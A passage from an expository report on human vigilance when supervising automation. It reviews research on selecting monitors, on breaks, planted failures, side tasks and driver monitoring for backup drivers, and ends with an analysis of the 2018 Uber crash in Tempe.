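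In the lognormal example, with 0.5% of drivers never responding, 99% would take over within 9.1 seconds. A designer could start by adding 4 seconds for the manoeuvre, because Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which that was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate. The total warning time is then about 13 seconds, or 470 metres at 130 km/h. If the car can detect a stopped vehicle only 250 metres ahead, it has less than 7 seconds before impact. It can stop within about 163 metres by braking at 4 m/s², so it should start braking at once instead of waiting for the driver.

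## Selecting people for monitoring work

Longer warnings help both slow and fast drivers, but an employer that hires people to monitor automation, such as a company testing prototype cars, can also try to choose people who are good at it. Carmakers can't choose their customers this way. Selection is worthwhile if people differ enough in how well they monitor, those differences last from day to day and from the test to the job, and a test can predict them before anyone is hired.

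### How much people differ

*An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1980), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an early result from Norman Mackworth. People who detected 92% of signals in the first hour averaged 87% over the next three hours, while those who began at 70% fell below 50%. The gap between the groups grew from 22 percentage points to more than 37. It would have shrunk if the first-hour gap had been mostly luck.

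People also differ widely in how much their response speed changes during a task. *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue* reports on 332 young adults who did the Psychomotor Vigilance Task for 20 minutes. They were 14.2% slower on average in the last four minutes than in the first four, but one person slowed by 101.4% and another became 12.9% faster.

When a task is easy, people may differ in how fast they respond but miss similar numbers of signals. Thackray and Touchstone had 45 people watch a simulated radar screen for two hours and report aircraft whose displayed altitude went outside a set range. Thirty-five of them missed at most one of the 40 signals, each of which stayed on the screen for up to a minute. But the ten slowest people took 16.5 seconds on average to respond, while the ten fastest took 8.1. An employer hiring for a similar job could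 select for speed but would gain little by selecting for the share of signals people detect.

### Whether the differences last

Thackray and Touchstone cite two studies in which people who did well in one session tended to do well in the next. In one of them, by Buckner and colleagues, people who did well on one type of vigilance task did not consistently do well on another. Later studies found fairly high correlations between people's performance on tasks that were similar in type and difficulty.

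A single short test can still give a poor estimate of a person's ability. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than chance. Researchers can estimate it by testing people twice and correlating the results. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* lists these correlations for continuous performance tests, in which people respond to certain items in a stream. They range from 0.51 to 0.73 for false reports, but the only one for misses is 0.42. By a standard formula, averaging four sessions would raise the reliability for misses to about 0.74.

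Some people also cope consistently worse with lost sleep than others. In *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures*, participants stayed awake for at least 26 hours on two occasions. Agreement between the two occasions was 0.79 for the number of very slow responses and 0.85 for average response time, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss* found similar consistency over months and years. However, people's ratings of how they felt did not match their test results, so asking applicants how well they cope with night shifts is a poor substitute for testing them.

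Few employers could keep applicants awake all night to test them, and testing them when rested is a limited alternative. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, adolescents who had more very slow responses when rested also accumulated them faster during a first week of short sleep. But none of the measures taken when they were rested predicted how much their typical response time increased that week.

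### Overall level and decline

An employer could look for people who detect many failures overall or people whose detection declines little during a watch. The overall level usually matters more. Someone whose detection rate falls from 95% to 80% still detects a larger share of failures throughout the watch than someone who stays at 70%. The two qualities are only loosely related. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, the correlation between average response time and the amount of slowing was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

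Decline is also harder to measure, because it is the difference between two scores. Subtracting one from the other removes much of the lasting ability that they share but keeps the chance errors in both. If the early and late scores vary equally, each has reliability r, and the correlation between them is c, then

reliability of the decline = (r − c)/(1 − c)

reliability of the average = (r + c)/(1 + c)

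With r = 0.8 and c = 0.7, the reliability is 0.88 for the average but only 0.33 for the decline. Even a test that perfectly predicted people's true decline would correlate at only about 0.58 (the square root of 0.33) with their measured decline.

Real data show the same problem. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* analysed 589 people and found the reliability of most decline scores "problematic", though overall scores on the same test seem more reliable. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, allowing each person a different rate of decline did not improve the fit of some statistical models. People may therefore differ too little in decline for employers to use it to select them, at least in tasks of 9 to 18 minutes.

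### Personality and ability

Thackray and Touchstone mainly wanted to find tests that predict whose performance will decline. Before the radar task, their participants spent about three hours on personality questionnaires and attention tests. These tests, along with some measures taken during and after the task, gave 28 possible predictors. The researchers then compared the ten people who slowed most with the ten who slowed least.

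The groups differed on 6 of the 28 predictors, but the researchers counted any difference that chance would produce less than 10% of the time, so they should have expected about three even if nothing predicted decline. One of the six was a liking for new experiences, which was higher in people who declined least, though the researchers thought this was probably a coincidence. Two others, heart rate variability and how monotonous people found the task, came from the radar session, so an employer could not have used them to select people beforehand.

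In the whole group, none of the six had a correlation with decline stronger than 0.27. The most useful test was a search for a letter I among 111 Ts. The number of targets people missed correlated 0.27 with how much they slowed on the radar task and 0.36 with how slow they were overall. False reports on the same test had a slightly stronger correlation with overall slowness, at 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation (0.42 squared).

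Larger searches for predictors did little better. McGrath and colleagues gave 54 men a wide range of tests and 32 hours of monitoring. Only one test, which involved putting dots inside rows of printed Os, still predicted performance significantly in a follow-up study. Waag tried 67 measures on 478 people and combined 12 of them into an equation whose predictions correlated 0.40 with the number of signals detected. The strongest single predictor, being female, accounted for only 4% of the variation. Since Waag chose the 12 measures using the same people, the equation would probably predict less well in a new group.

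Personality traits are generally weak predictors of how well people monitor. Several early studies found that detection declined mostly in extraverts, but Thackray and Touchstone's two groups had almost the same extraversion scores. In *Individual differences in vigilance* (2010), Shaw, Matthews and colleagues found that personality traits only weakly predicted the detection rates of 210 people, although extraverts tended to detect less.

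The evidence on optimism is inconsistent. Helton and colleagues reported in 1999 that detection declined more steeply in pessimists. *Individual differences in performance, workload, and stress in sustained attention* (Szalma, 2009) tested 96 students on a longer and probably easier task and found that neither optimism nor pessimism predicted their overall accuracy or its decline. Pessimism did affect how demanding or stressful some students found the work. A sample of 96 can't rule out a correlation of up to about 0.2, but a correlation that small would be of little use for hiring.

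Mental ability predicts monitoring performance somewhat better. In the feedback experiments, reasoning ability correlated with sensitivity at 0.25 and 0.19. People with lower scores also declined more and benefited most from feedback, which barely helped those with the highest scores. An employer that already gives its monitors feedback therefore has less to gain from selecting for reasoning ability.

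*Vigilant Warrior™* (Weldon and Shingledecker, 2009) compared many of these predictors in one experiment. In a demanding 12-minute task, 210 students watched pairs of letters flash on a screen. Half did a simultaneous task, reporting any matching pair, and the other half did a successive task, reporting only the pair "OO". The table shows the predictors' correlations with the number of signals detected.

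| Measure | Simultaneous task | Successive task |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning with sets of letters | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Absent-mindedness and disorganisation | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Impulsivity | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Sleep quality questionnaire | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Engagement, rated before the task | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Engagement, rated after the task | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Coping by concentrating on the task | 0.28 | 0.40 |
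| Coping by avoiding the task | −0.43 | −0.30 |

With 105 people in each column, correlations between about −0.19 and 0.19 could easily be chance. All the correlations for personality and sleep measures in the table fall within that range. Shaw and colleagues probably used the same data, because the number of people matches and Weldon and Shingledecker thank several of the same researchers. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence against personality tests.

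The strongest correlations in the table are with how people felt and coped during the task. Cause and effect are unclear, because people who notice they are doing badly may lose interest. Unlike a student volunteer, an applicant who wants the job also has a reason to claim to be engaged.

### Predictors and types of task

Some of these differences between the columns may mean that different monitoring tasks require different abilities. Matthews, Davies and Holley (1993), in *Cognitive Predictors of Vigilance*, investigated this in three studies of tasks with high event rates. They expected a demanding visual search test to predict performance better in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones, because in theory successive tasks draw more heavily on a limited supply of attention. Search speed and accuracy predicted sensitivity in three of four successive tasks, but in only one of four simultaneous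 tasks.

If this pattern is real, no single test will work equally well for every monitoring job. A search test might help a factory choose inspectors who have to remember the correct fill level of a bottle, but it might be of little use if they can compare each bottle with a correctly filled one beside the belt. However, the evidence for the pattern is thin. If the test predicted four of the eight tasks at random, at least three of those four would be successive tasks about a quarter of the time. The gap between the two vocabulary correlations in the table could also be due to chance, and the reasoning test predicted performance equally well on both tasks.

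The researchers found few predictors of decline, "possibly for statistical reasons", which fits the low reliability of decline scores. They concluded that short cognitive tests may be unable to predict much of the variation in vigilance. *Predicting Performance, Subjective States And Coping Strategy In A Vigilance Task* (Teo, Szalma and Schmidt, 2011) recommends studying the effects of personality separately for each combination of task features. Until those studies exist, an employer should use a test that requires the same kind of comparison as the job.

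### Short work samples and reactions to strain

An employer can also give applicants a short version of the work and measure how well they do and how they react to it. Weldon and Shingledecker developed this idea into Vigilant Warrior, a 45-minute set of computer tests for choosing military personnel. It includes the 12-minute letter task, short ability tests, and questionnaires about stress and coping.

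The researchers tested it on 462 people, who then spent an hour watching a simulated battlefield map. A tank's two gun barrels appeared for a twentieth of a second at a time. In the simultaneous version, people reported when the barrels differed in length. In the successive versions, they reported when both barrels were longer than a standard they had to remember. Some people doing a successive version also got cues about upcoming signals, and others had to answer spoken questions.

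In the simultaneous version, the ability tests accounted for 8.6% of the variation in average sensitivity. The letter task added 19.8%, and engagement after the letter task added another 4.3%. Predictions based on all three correlated at 0.57 with actual performance. For the successive versions, the published correlation was 0.62, but that includes differences between the three versions as well as differences between people. Without the differences between versions, it is about 0.56. Personality was again unrelated to performance.

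These are good results for a 45-minute test. They partly held up in new people, because the researchers had chosen the measures in the earlier experiment. But the researchers used the same 462 people to pick engagement as the best of the stress and coping measures and to calculate each predictor's weight. A standard correction for the number of predictors lowers the 0.57 only to about 0.55.

The bigger question is how well the test would predict performance at work. Participants did the hour-long task straight after the test, so someone who was tired or unmotivated that day would have done badly on both. The test and the task both required people to notice brief, frequent signals, whereas someone supervising a car months after taking the test has to notice rare failures that may last several seconds. Field testing in the military was still under way in 2009. Weldon worked for a company involved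 in the project, so an independent evaluation would be especially useful.

Other researchers have added a physical measure of how people react to demanding work. In *Cerebral Blood Flow Velocity and Task Engagement as Predictors of Vigilance Performance*, Reinerman, Matthews and colleagues had people spend six minutes tracking a target, remembering words and comparing lines. They measured engagement and the speed of blood flow in the brain, then used both to predict performance on a 36-minute vigilance task.

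Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2011), in *Selection For Vigilance Assignments*, concluded that traditional selection by age, sex, aptitude, eyesight, hearing or personality had been ineffective. They reported that blood flow and people's self-reported state during a short set of demanding tasks predicted performance on later vigilance tasks. This approach depends less on what people say about themselves, but it requires ultrasound equipment and an operator. Measuring blood flow would be worth the trouble only if it added a good deal to the prediction from a 12-minute computer task.

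Reactions to strain may also predict performance differently in more complex jobs. In a two-hour drone simulation, 131 students supervised four aircraft and checked the automation's interpretation of images. Personality traits predicted their performance no better than chance, although conscientious students were less distressed. Students who felt more distressed afterwards had been less accurate on the harder task when the automation was less reliable, but tended to have been more accurate when it was more reliable. Because the students rated their distress after the work, the experiment doesn't show that an employer could identify better monitors in advance.

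Engagement also changes from day to day, so measuring it may be more useful during work than in hiring. *Task Engagement And Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017) suggests using engagement to monitor operators whose jobs require vigilance.

### How much selection could gain

To estimate the benefit of a test, an employer needs its validity, which is the correlation between applicants' test scores and their later performance at work. If both are roughly bell-shaped, then

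average gain = validity × average standardised test score of those hired × standard deviation of performance

A standardised score is the number of standard deviations above the applicants' average. If an employer hires the top half of applicants, those hired average 0.80. The top fifth average 1.40 and the top tenth 1.75.

Suppose applicants would catch 81% of failures on average during a two-hour watch, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a figure chosen for illustration). The table shows how many points different tests would add to the average for those hired.

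| Share of applicants hired | Reasoning test (validity 0.25) | Waag's equation (0.40) | Vigilant Warrior (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| One in five | 3.5 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| One in ten | 4.4 | 7.0 | 9.7 |

All three validities come from laboratory tasks, so the gains at work would probably be smaller. The gains would also halve if people differed half as much, for instance because the employer had already screened out the weakest applicants.

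An employer that used Vigilant Warrior to hire one applicant in five would offset about three-quarters of the typical 10-point decline in Teichner's pooled studies. A reasoning test would offset about a third. If the people hired through Vigilant Warrior declined as much as everyone else, they would start near 98% instead of 90% and end near 88% instead of 80%. They might decline somewhat less, as Mackworth's best performers did.

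These averages include many disappointing hires. With a validity of 0.55, about 19% of those hired from the top fifth would be worse monitors than the average applicant, and with a validity of 0.25, about 36% would be. An employer that can afford only one monitor per vehicle should therefore keep measuring people's performance after hiring them.

High ability doesn't prevent decline either. In the third feedback experiment, students at a highly selective university scored more than a standard deviation higher on reasoning than participants in the first. They detected more signals, but their measured sensitivity still fell significantly in both halves of an 18-minute task.

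Expertise also gives limited protection against missed signals. Trained radar operators missed more submarines as their watches went on, and experienced mammogram readers missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Age is not a good basis for hiring backup drivers either, because Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time.

None of these tests shows who will keep checking a machine that hasn't failed for months. Thackray and Touchstone's radar task had 20 signals an hour, so participants had no chance to get used to watching for long periods when nothing happened. An employer would need gaze recordings and occasional surprise tests of people already in the job to see who keeps checking.

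An employer that still wants a selection test could adapt the planted-failure test described earlier:

1. Use the same kind of comparison and roughly the same display as the job.
2. Test each applicant on at least two days, score their overall detection and false alarms, and ignore small differences in decline.
3. Hire some applicants without regard to their scores at first, and compare everyone's scores with their later performance at work. If the employer hired only high scorers, the scores would vary too little to show the test's true validity.
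4. Set the weights for combining several measures in one group of people and check them in another.

The third step takes patience, because chance strongly affects correlations in small groups. If the true validity is 0.3, a trial with 50 people could easily produce any figure from about 0.02 to 0.53. With 200 people, the range would still be about 0.17 to 0.42.

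## Choosing watch lengths, alerts and tasks that keep a monitor attentive

Working conditions can affect detection as much as who does the monitoring, and an employer can change them for existing staff. The length of the watch is the easiest to change.

### Watch length and breaks

At European airports, cabin baggage screeners normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least 10. The rule, set by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), applies only when bags arrive without a pause. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the limit probably came from laboratory vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening.

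Researchers tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to 60 minutes in a room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The airport's software projected images of weapons and bombs into some bags, so the researchers could count how many the screeners caught. Screeners with the longer limit caught 85.5% of these threats, and the others caught 85.7%. In the longer sessions, screeners caught fewer threats over time only when they were working through images quickly, which applied to about 15% of images.

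The trial is good evidence against a strict 20-minute limit but weaker evidence for a full hour, because sessions under the longer limit averaged only 35 minutes and screeners could stop when they felt tired. The trial also had so few people that the true difference between the groups could be 4 or 5 percentage points in either direction.

Other studies of screeners fit this result. Meuter and Lacherez found that the hit rate was stable at a slow pace, but when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no decline during an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks, but people who took breaks were less distressed. A limit of 30 to 40 minutes therefore seems reasonable at an ordinary pace, and 20 minutes at a fast one.

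But a screener makes a decision every few seconds, while a passive monitor may have nothing to do for hours. Breaks have helped more in monotonous tasks. Klein and Feltmate describe Jenkins's clock-watching experiment, in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection and the slowing of responses.

What people do during the interruption also matters. In another experiment by Helton and Russell, with 266 students, a short rest improved measured sensitivity, but switching to watching for a letter left it no better than continuing the original task did. Moving someone from one screen to a similar one may therefore do little good. Airport screeners often have a more promising arrangement, in which they rotate through different jobs at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand.

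The benefit of a break doesn't last long. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work, but cites two studies in which controllers' attention improved only for the first half hour after a break. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, a 15-minute rest made people respond faster immediately afterwards but not by the end of the session. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they made people feel more energetic but did not improve performance on demanding mental tasks.

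Teichner's average curve gives a rough idea of the possible gain from shorter watches. If every break fully restored detection, a monitor would catch about 87% of failures in 20-minute watches and 83% in 60-minute ones. An employer has to weigh those 4 points against the extra handovers. A new monitor doesn't yet know what the process has been doing, so the two monitors should overlap for a few minutes. A lone test driver has to stop the car to take a break.

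If each watch starts with poorer detection than the one before, the breaks are too short or too far apart. Faster decisions are a less obvious warning. In the airport trial, screeners sped up and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, even at a slow pace. A manager could take this for growing efficiency, and it may be if hits hold steady, but at a fast pace hits fell too.

### Feedback and planted signals

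Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one. Threat image projection, the software used in the airport trial, adds fake threats to the images of 1% to 4% of bags and immediately shows screeners whether they caught one. Screeners therefore expect more threats and get feedback that the job otherwise rarely provides.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect of planted targets in a laboratory search for the letters T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people became much better at finding that letter (an effect size of 0.82, conventionally large) but no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the less common letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance.

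False alarms stayed below 2%, so the improvement did not come from people reporting targets indiscriminately. Frequently planting a letter improved its detection even without feedback. Feedback seemed to matter more for the letter that was seldom planted, perhaps because it showed people the targets they had missed.

However, both planted and real targets were far more common in these searches than they are at airports. A quarter of all searches contained a planted target, and a fifth of the ordinary searches contained a real one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection increased at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that did not. This is encouraging, but the airports that chose to adopt it may have improved in other ways at the same time.

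Screeners who were better at finding fake threats also tended to be better at finding real ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared 1.2 million responses to fake threats with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. A screener whose score on fake threats was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the usual odds of finding a real one, which would raise the detection rate from 79% to about 85%.

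The scores therefore predict real performance but overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats. The scores don't show that practice on fakes makes anyone better at finding real ones, since a talented screener would do well on both tests without any practice.

Some projected threats are easy to recognise as fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons. They may also assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it has added nothing.

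The clearest sign of trouble is that scores on planted threats rise without a matching rise in scores on covert tests. At the airport in the 2025 study, scores on planted threats rose over four years, possibly because screeners had seen the images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

They also found that about 100 planted threats per person were enough for a rough comparison of individual screeners while the images were still challenging, but decisions affecting someone's job required more than 200 on average. A company that wanted 100 planted failures per test driver every six months would need about four a week. It can't safely make a car fail to brake on a public road, so it would have to use a simulator, a closed track or recordings. It should also vary the kinds of failure.

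### A second activity

A bored monitor often finds something else to do. In 2013, Mary Cummings and colleagues had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer mostly paid attention, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He regularly switched between the vehicles and his distractions, checking often enough to give input when it was needed.

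The experiment shows that some people can combine monitoring with other activities. But Cummings and colleagues did not randomly assign people to be distracted, so the result doesn't show that distraction helped. Answering a prompt from the system is also easier to do alongside other activities than noticing an unannounced failure.

Driving studies suggest that a side task can keep people awake. In a 2015 simulator experiment by David Miller and colleagues, people who read or watched a video showed fewer signs of drowsiness than people who only supervised the car. But a task that occupies the eyes can delay the first look at the road, as Tetris did in Marberger's experiment.

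This conflict arises because alertness, as Hemmerich and colleagues use the term, isn't directed at anything specific. A crossword can keep a driver alert while taking their attention off the road. Even an activity that helps performance may not keep people's thoughts on the job. *Short Intervention during Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* reports that short breaks and task switches kept performance up, but people's minds wandered as much as before.

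A side task can keep a driver awake but make them less aware of failures, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the job. Suppose that on a night drive, a driver with no side task is asleep 10% of the time and notices 80% of failures when awake, or 72% overall. A driver playing a game never falls asleep but notices only 60%. If the driver has to find failures unaided, the game makes the car less safe. But if the car reliably issues takeover requests and allows enough time to respond, the driver playing the game will be awake for all of them, compared with 90% for the other driver.

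A side task for a driver who must watch the road should leave the eyes and hands free. Conversation or an audiobook is better than a screen, though either can still take attention from the road. Describing hazards aloud might be better still, because the driver has to look at the road to do it. The side task is too absorbing if the driver starts looking up later than before or finishes a turn in a game before responding.

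### Returning control to the person

Another way to keep a monitor involved is to occasionally give them back part of the work. In adaptive allocation, the system decides when to do this, based on a schedule or on how well the person is monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested both versions in 1996 with a flight simulation in which participants had to catch the engine malfunctions that an automated routine missed. The simulation was similar to the one Parasuraman had used to demonstrate complacency.

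All participants detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Participants in two groups then handled the engine task themselves for ten minutes, although in the performance-based group only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. When the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people whose automation had run throughout.

Doing the task themselves may have reminded people what a malfunction looked like, or shown them that they needed to keep checking. Ten minutes of manual work is also easier to arrange than realistic planted failures. A company could have its test drivers steer for ten minutes every hour on long motorway trips, which would also help preserve their driving skills. But the experiment involved frequent failures over an hour and a half, so the benefit might fade before a failure that comes months later.

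Every change of control creates some risk, because drivers can steer unsteadily for many seconds after taking over. A company should schedule these changes for quiet, straight roads. The periods of manual driving are too far apart if drivers' detection of failures drops back to its old level before the next one.

In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall describe surveillance research suggesting that people should do the main monitoring when a lot is happening, while machines cover the quiet periods. That would spare people the dullest part of the watch, but only if the machine can be trusted to recognise when a quiet period has ended.

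### Monitoring the driver

A car can monitor its driver with a camera or with a torque sensor, which measures the turning force that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The torque sensor may miss a light grip, and it can't detect where the driver is looking. A camera can track the driver's head and eyes but can't measure what the driver has understood. Some drivers get around these systems, which is easier when the system measures only force on the wheel.

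Drivers can comply with the alerts and still pay little attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. About half of the attention warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Warnings escalated less often after the first week, as drivers learned how to respond to them. Drivers who trigger fewer escalations may therefore have learned the system's timing rather than started watching the road more.

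Ford's camera had a similar weakness in the San Antonio crash, where a brief glance at the road reset its five-second timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would never hear an alert, despite watching the road only 4% of the time. Brief glances would be less effective at preventing alerts if the system added up all the time the driver had spent looking away over the past half minute.

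Better gaze tracking would still not be enough to show whether a driver understands the scene. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, some drivers hit an object while looking at it, and a gaze camera would have rated them as attentive. Occasionally asking drivers in a simulator about the traffic ahead would be a better test.

Evidence about crashes is also limited. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. Four months later, after more crashes, the road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the change was adequate. The new checks did not prevent every failure of supervision, but the crashes alone don't show whether such failures became rarer. Tesla would need to publish crashes per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads.

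### Alerts, stimulants, second operators and training

When a system can detect its own limits, the type of alert clearly affects how quickly drivers take over. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over more than a second faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual alert, and adding vibration to an audible request cut the predicted takeover time by about a third of a second. Drivers who get too many unnecessary alerts could learn to dismiss them without looking up. None of these alerts helps if the car doesn't detect the failure.

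Stimulants can improve detection as well as alertness, as benzedrine did in Mackworth's clock test. Much of the later evidence comes from people who had gone without sleep, and some of it measures only how they felt. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, describe a study of ten pilots who stayed awake for 37 hours and rated themselves more alert and confident after taking 100 mg of modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness. Greater confidence is a drawback if detection hasn't improved. Such drugs can cause headaches and insomnia, and an operator who regularly relies on them probably needs a different shift pattern.

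Two people watching the same display tend to miss the same things, so adding a second operator helps less than it would if their misses were independent. If each person catches 70% of failures, the pair will catch 91% if their misses are independent, but only 82% if half of each person's misses are failures that neither would recognise and the rest are independent. Each may also check less because the other is there.

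Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory experiment in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, and another in which it did not. They add that a second searcher may cost too much in practice. A cheaper option is to use the second person only when the first is most likely to miss something. Sharpe and Tyndall report that some hospitals automatically flag cases for another review if staff completed them at times when attention tends to be poor. An employer can check whether a second operator is helping by having both record their judgments separately and counting the failures that only one of them caught.

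Training works best when it includes feedback. Al-Shargie and colleagues cite studies in which people who had practised with feedback continued to perform better after the feedback stopped, at least on similar tasks. Letting people see the automation fail during training can also make them check it more. But training is a poor reason to lengthen a watch, because Sharpe and Tyndall cite research in which even intensively trained elite military personnel could not stay highly vigilant indefinitely.

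### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they help people detect failures without a prompt. The last four have shown improvements mainly in alertness, behaviour or response speed.

| Measure | What researchers have shown | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted signals and feedback | Better detection in several experiments | The gain may be limited to the kinds of failure planted |
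| Breaks and rotation | Better detection in monotonous tasks | Little or no gain for screeners at an ordinary pace |
| Periodic manual control | Better detection after ten minutes of manual work | The main evidence is one simulator experiment |
| Stimulants | Better detection in Mackworth's test | Side effects, and much later evidence comes from sleep-deprived people |
| Second operator | Better detection in some experiments but not others | Both people may miss the same failure |
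| Sound or vibration in alerts | Faster responses to a request | No help if the car issues no request |
| Driver monitoring | More time with eyes on the road or hands on the wheel | Drivers may still not understand that they must act |
| Side tasks | Less drowsiness | The task may take the driver's eyes off the road |
| Pauses of less than ten minutes in demanding mental work | More energy | No reliable improvement in performance |

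For a person who must find failures unaided, an employer should start with short watches, varied planted failures and regular periods of manual control. For a driver who only has to answer requests to take over, a loud alert and a check that the driver is awake matter more. Driver monitoring is useful in both jobs, because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't see a hazard, but an assessor shouldn't count it as proof that the driver will notice one.

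Few of these measures have been tested with failures as rare as those in a good automated car. An employer could run such a test by introducing a measure for a randomly chosen half of its drivers and, some months later, giving every driver a single surprise failure on a closed track. If the measure raised detection from 60% to 75%, the trial would need about 150 drivers in each half to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Companies with fewer drivers would have to pool their results.

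## Checking the estimates against backup operators in service

Most of the estimates so far come from experiments, in which people know they are being tested. Records of backup operators at work are a useful check, but few are detailed enough to show which step failed. One of the best is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the Uber crash in Tempe from the car's sensor logs and a camera facing the operator.

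### The Tempe crash

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber prototype, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph along a dry road with street lighting. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The operator was alone in the car, and her phone was streaming a television show.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
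|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approached at 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar, 350 feet away, and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Kept looking down |
| About 1 | Continued the delay | Looked up at the road |
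| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Kept looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

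Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator was supposed to take over if it was. After the delay, the car would brake hard if its hardest permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as alerting the operator when the delay began, but according to the NTSB's final report it gave no alert until the delay was over, so the design could work only if the operator was already watching.

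The operator therefore had to notice the danger unaided, and did not do so in time. Herzberg was in plain view, though the NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have seen her until the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. That driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Trained test drivers take about a second to respond to an alert, and probably somewhat longer when they have to spot the hazard themselves, so an attentive operator would probably have stopped in time.

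The car may not have needed to stop completely to avoid Herzberg. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and, in 17 of the variations, slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

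The operator had more trouble noticing without an alert that she needed to take over than resuming control. She started to steer about a second after looking up, roughly as fast as trained test drivers respond to alerts. She could evidently respond to an alert herself. About 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, the car had sounded one because the automation was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. It hardly matters whether steering left was the right response, because she did it too late to have any effect.

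The crash also doesn't look like the gradual decline that Mackworth measured. The operator had been supervising the automation for only 19 minutes since that handover, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Uber would have learned little about this risk from a detection test, because she was often not looking. The earlier worked example used a 90% chance of looking in time, which would have been much too high for this operator.

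### The operator's responsibility and Uber's

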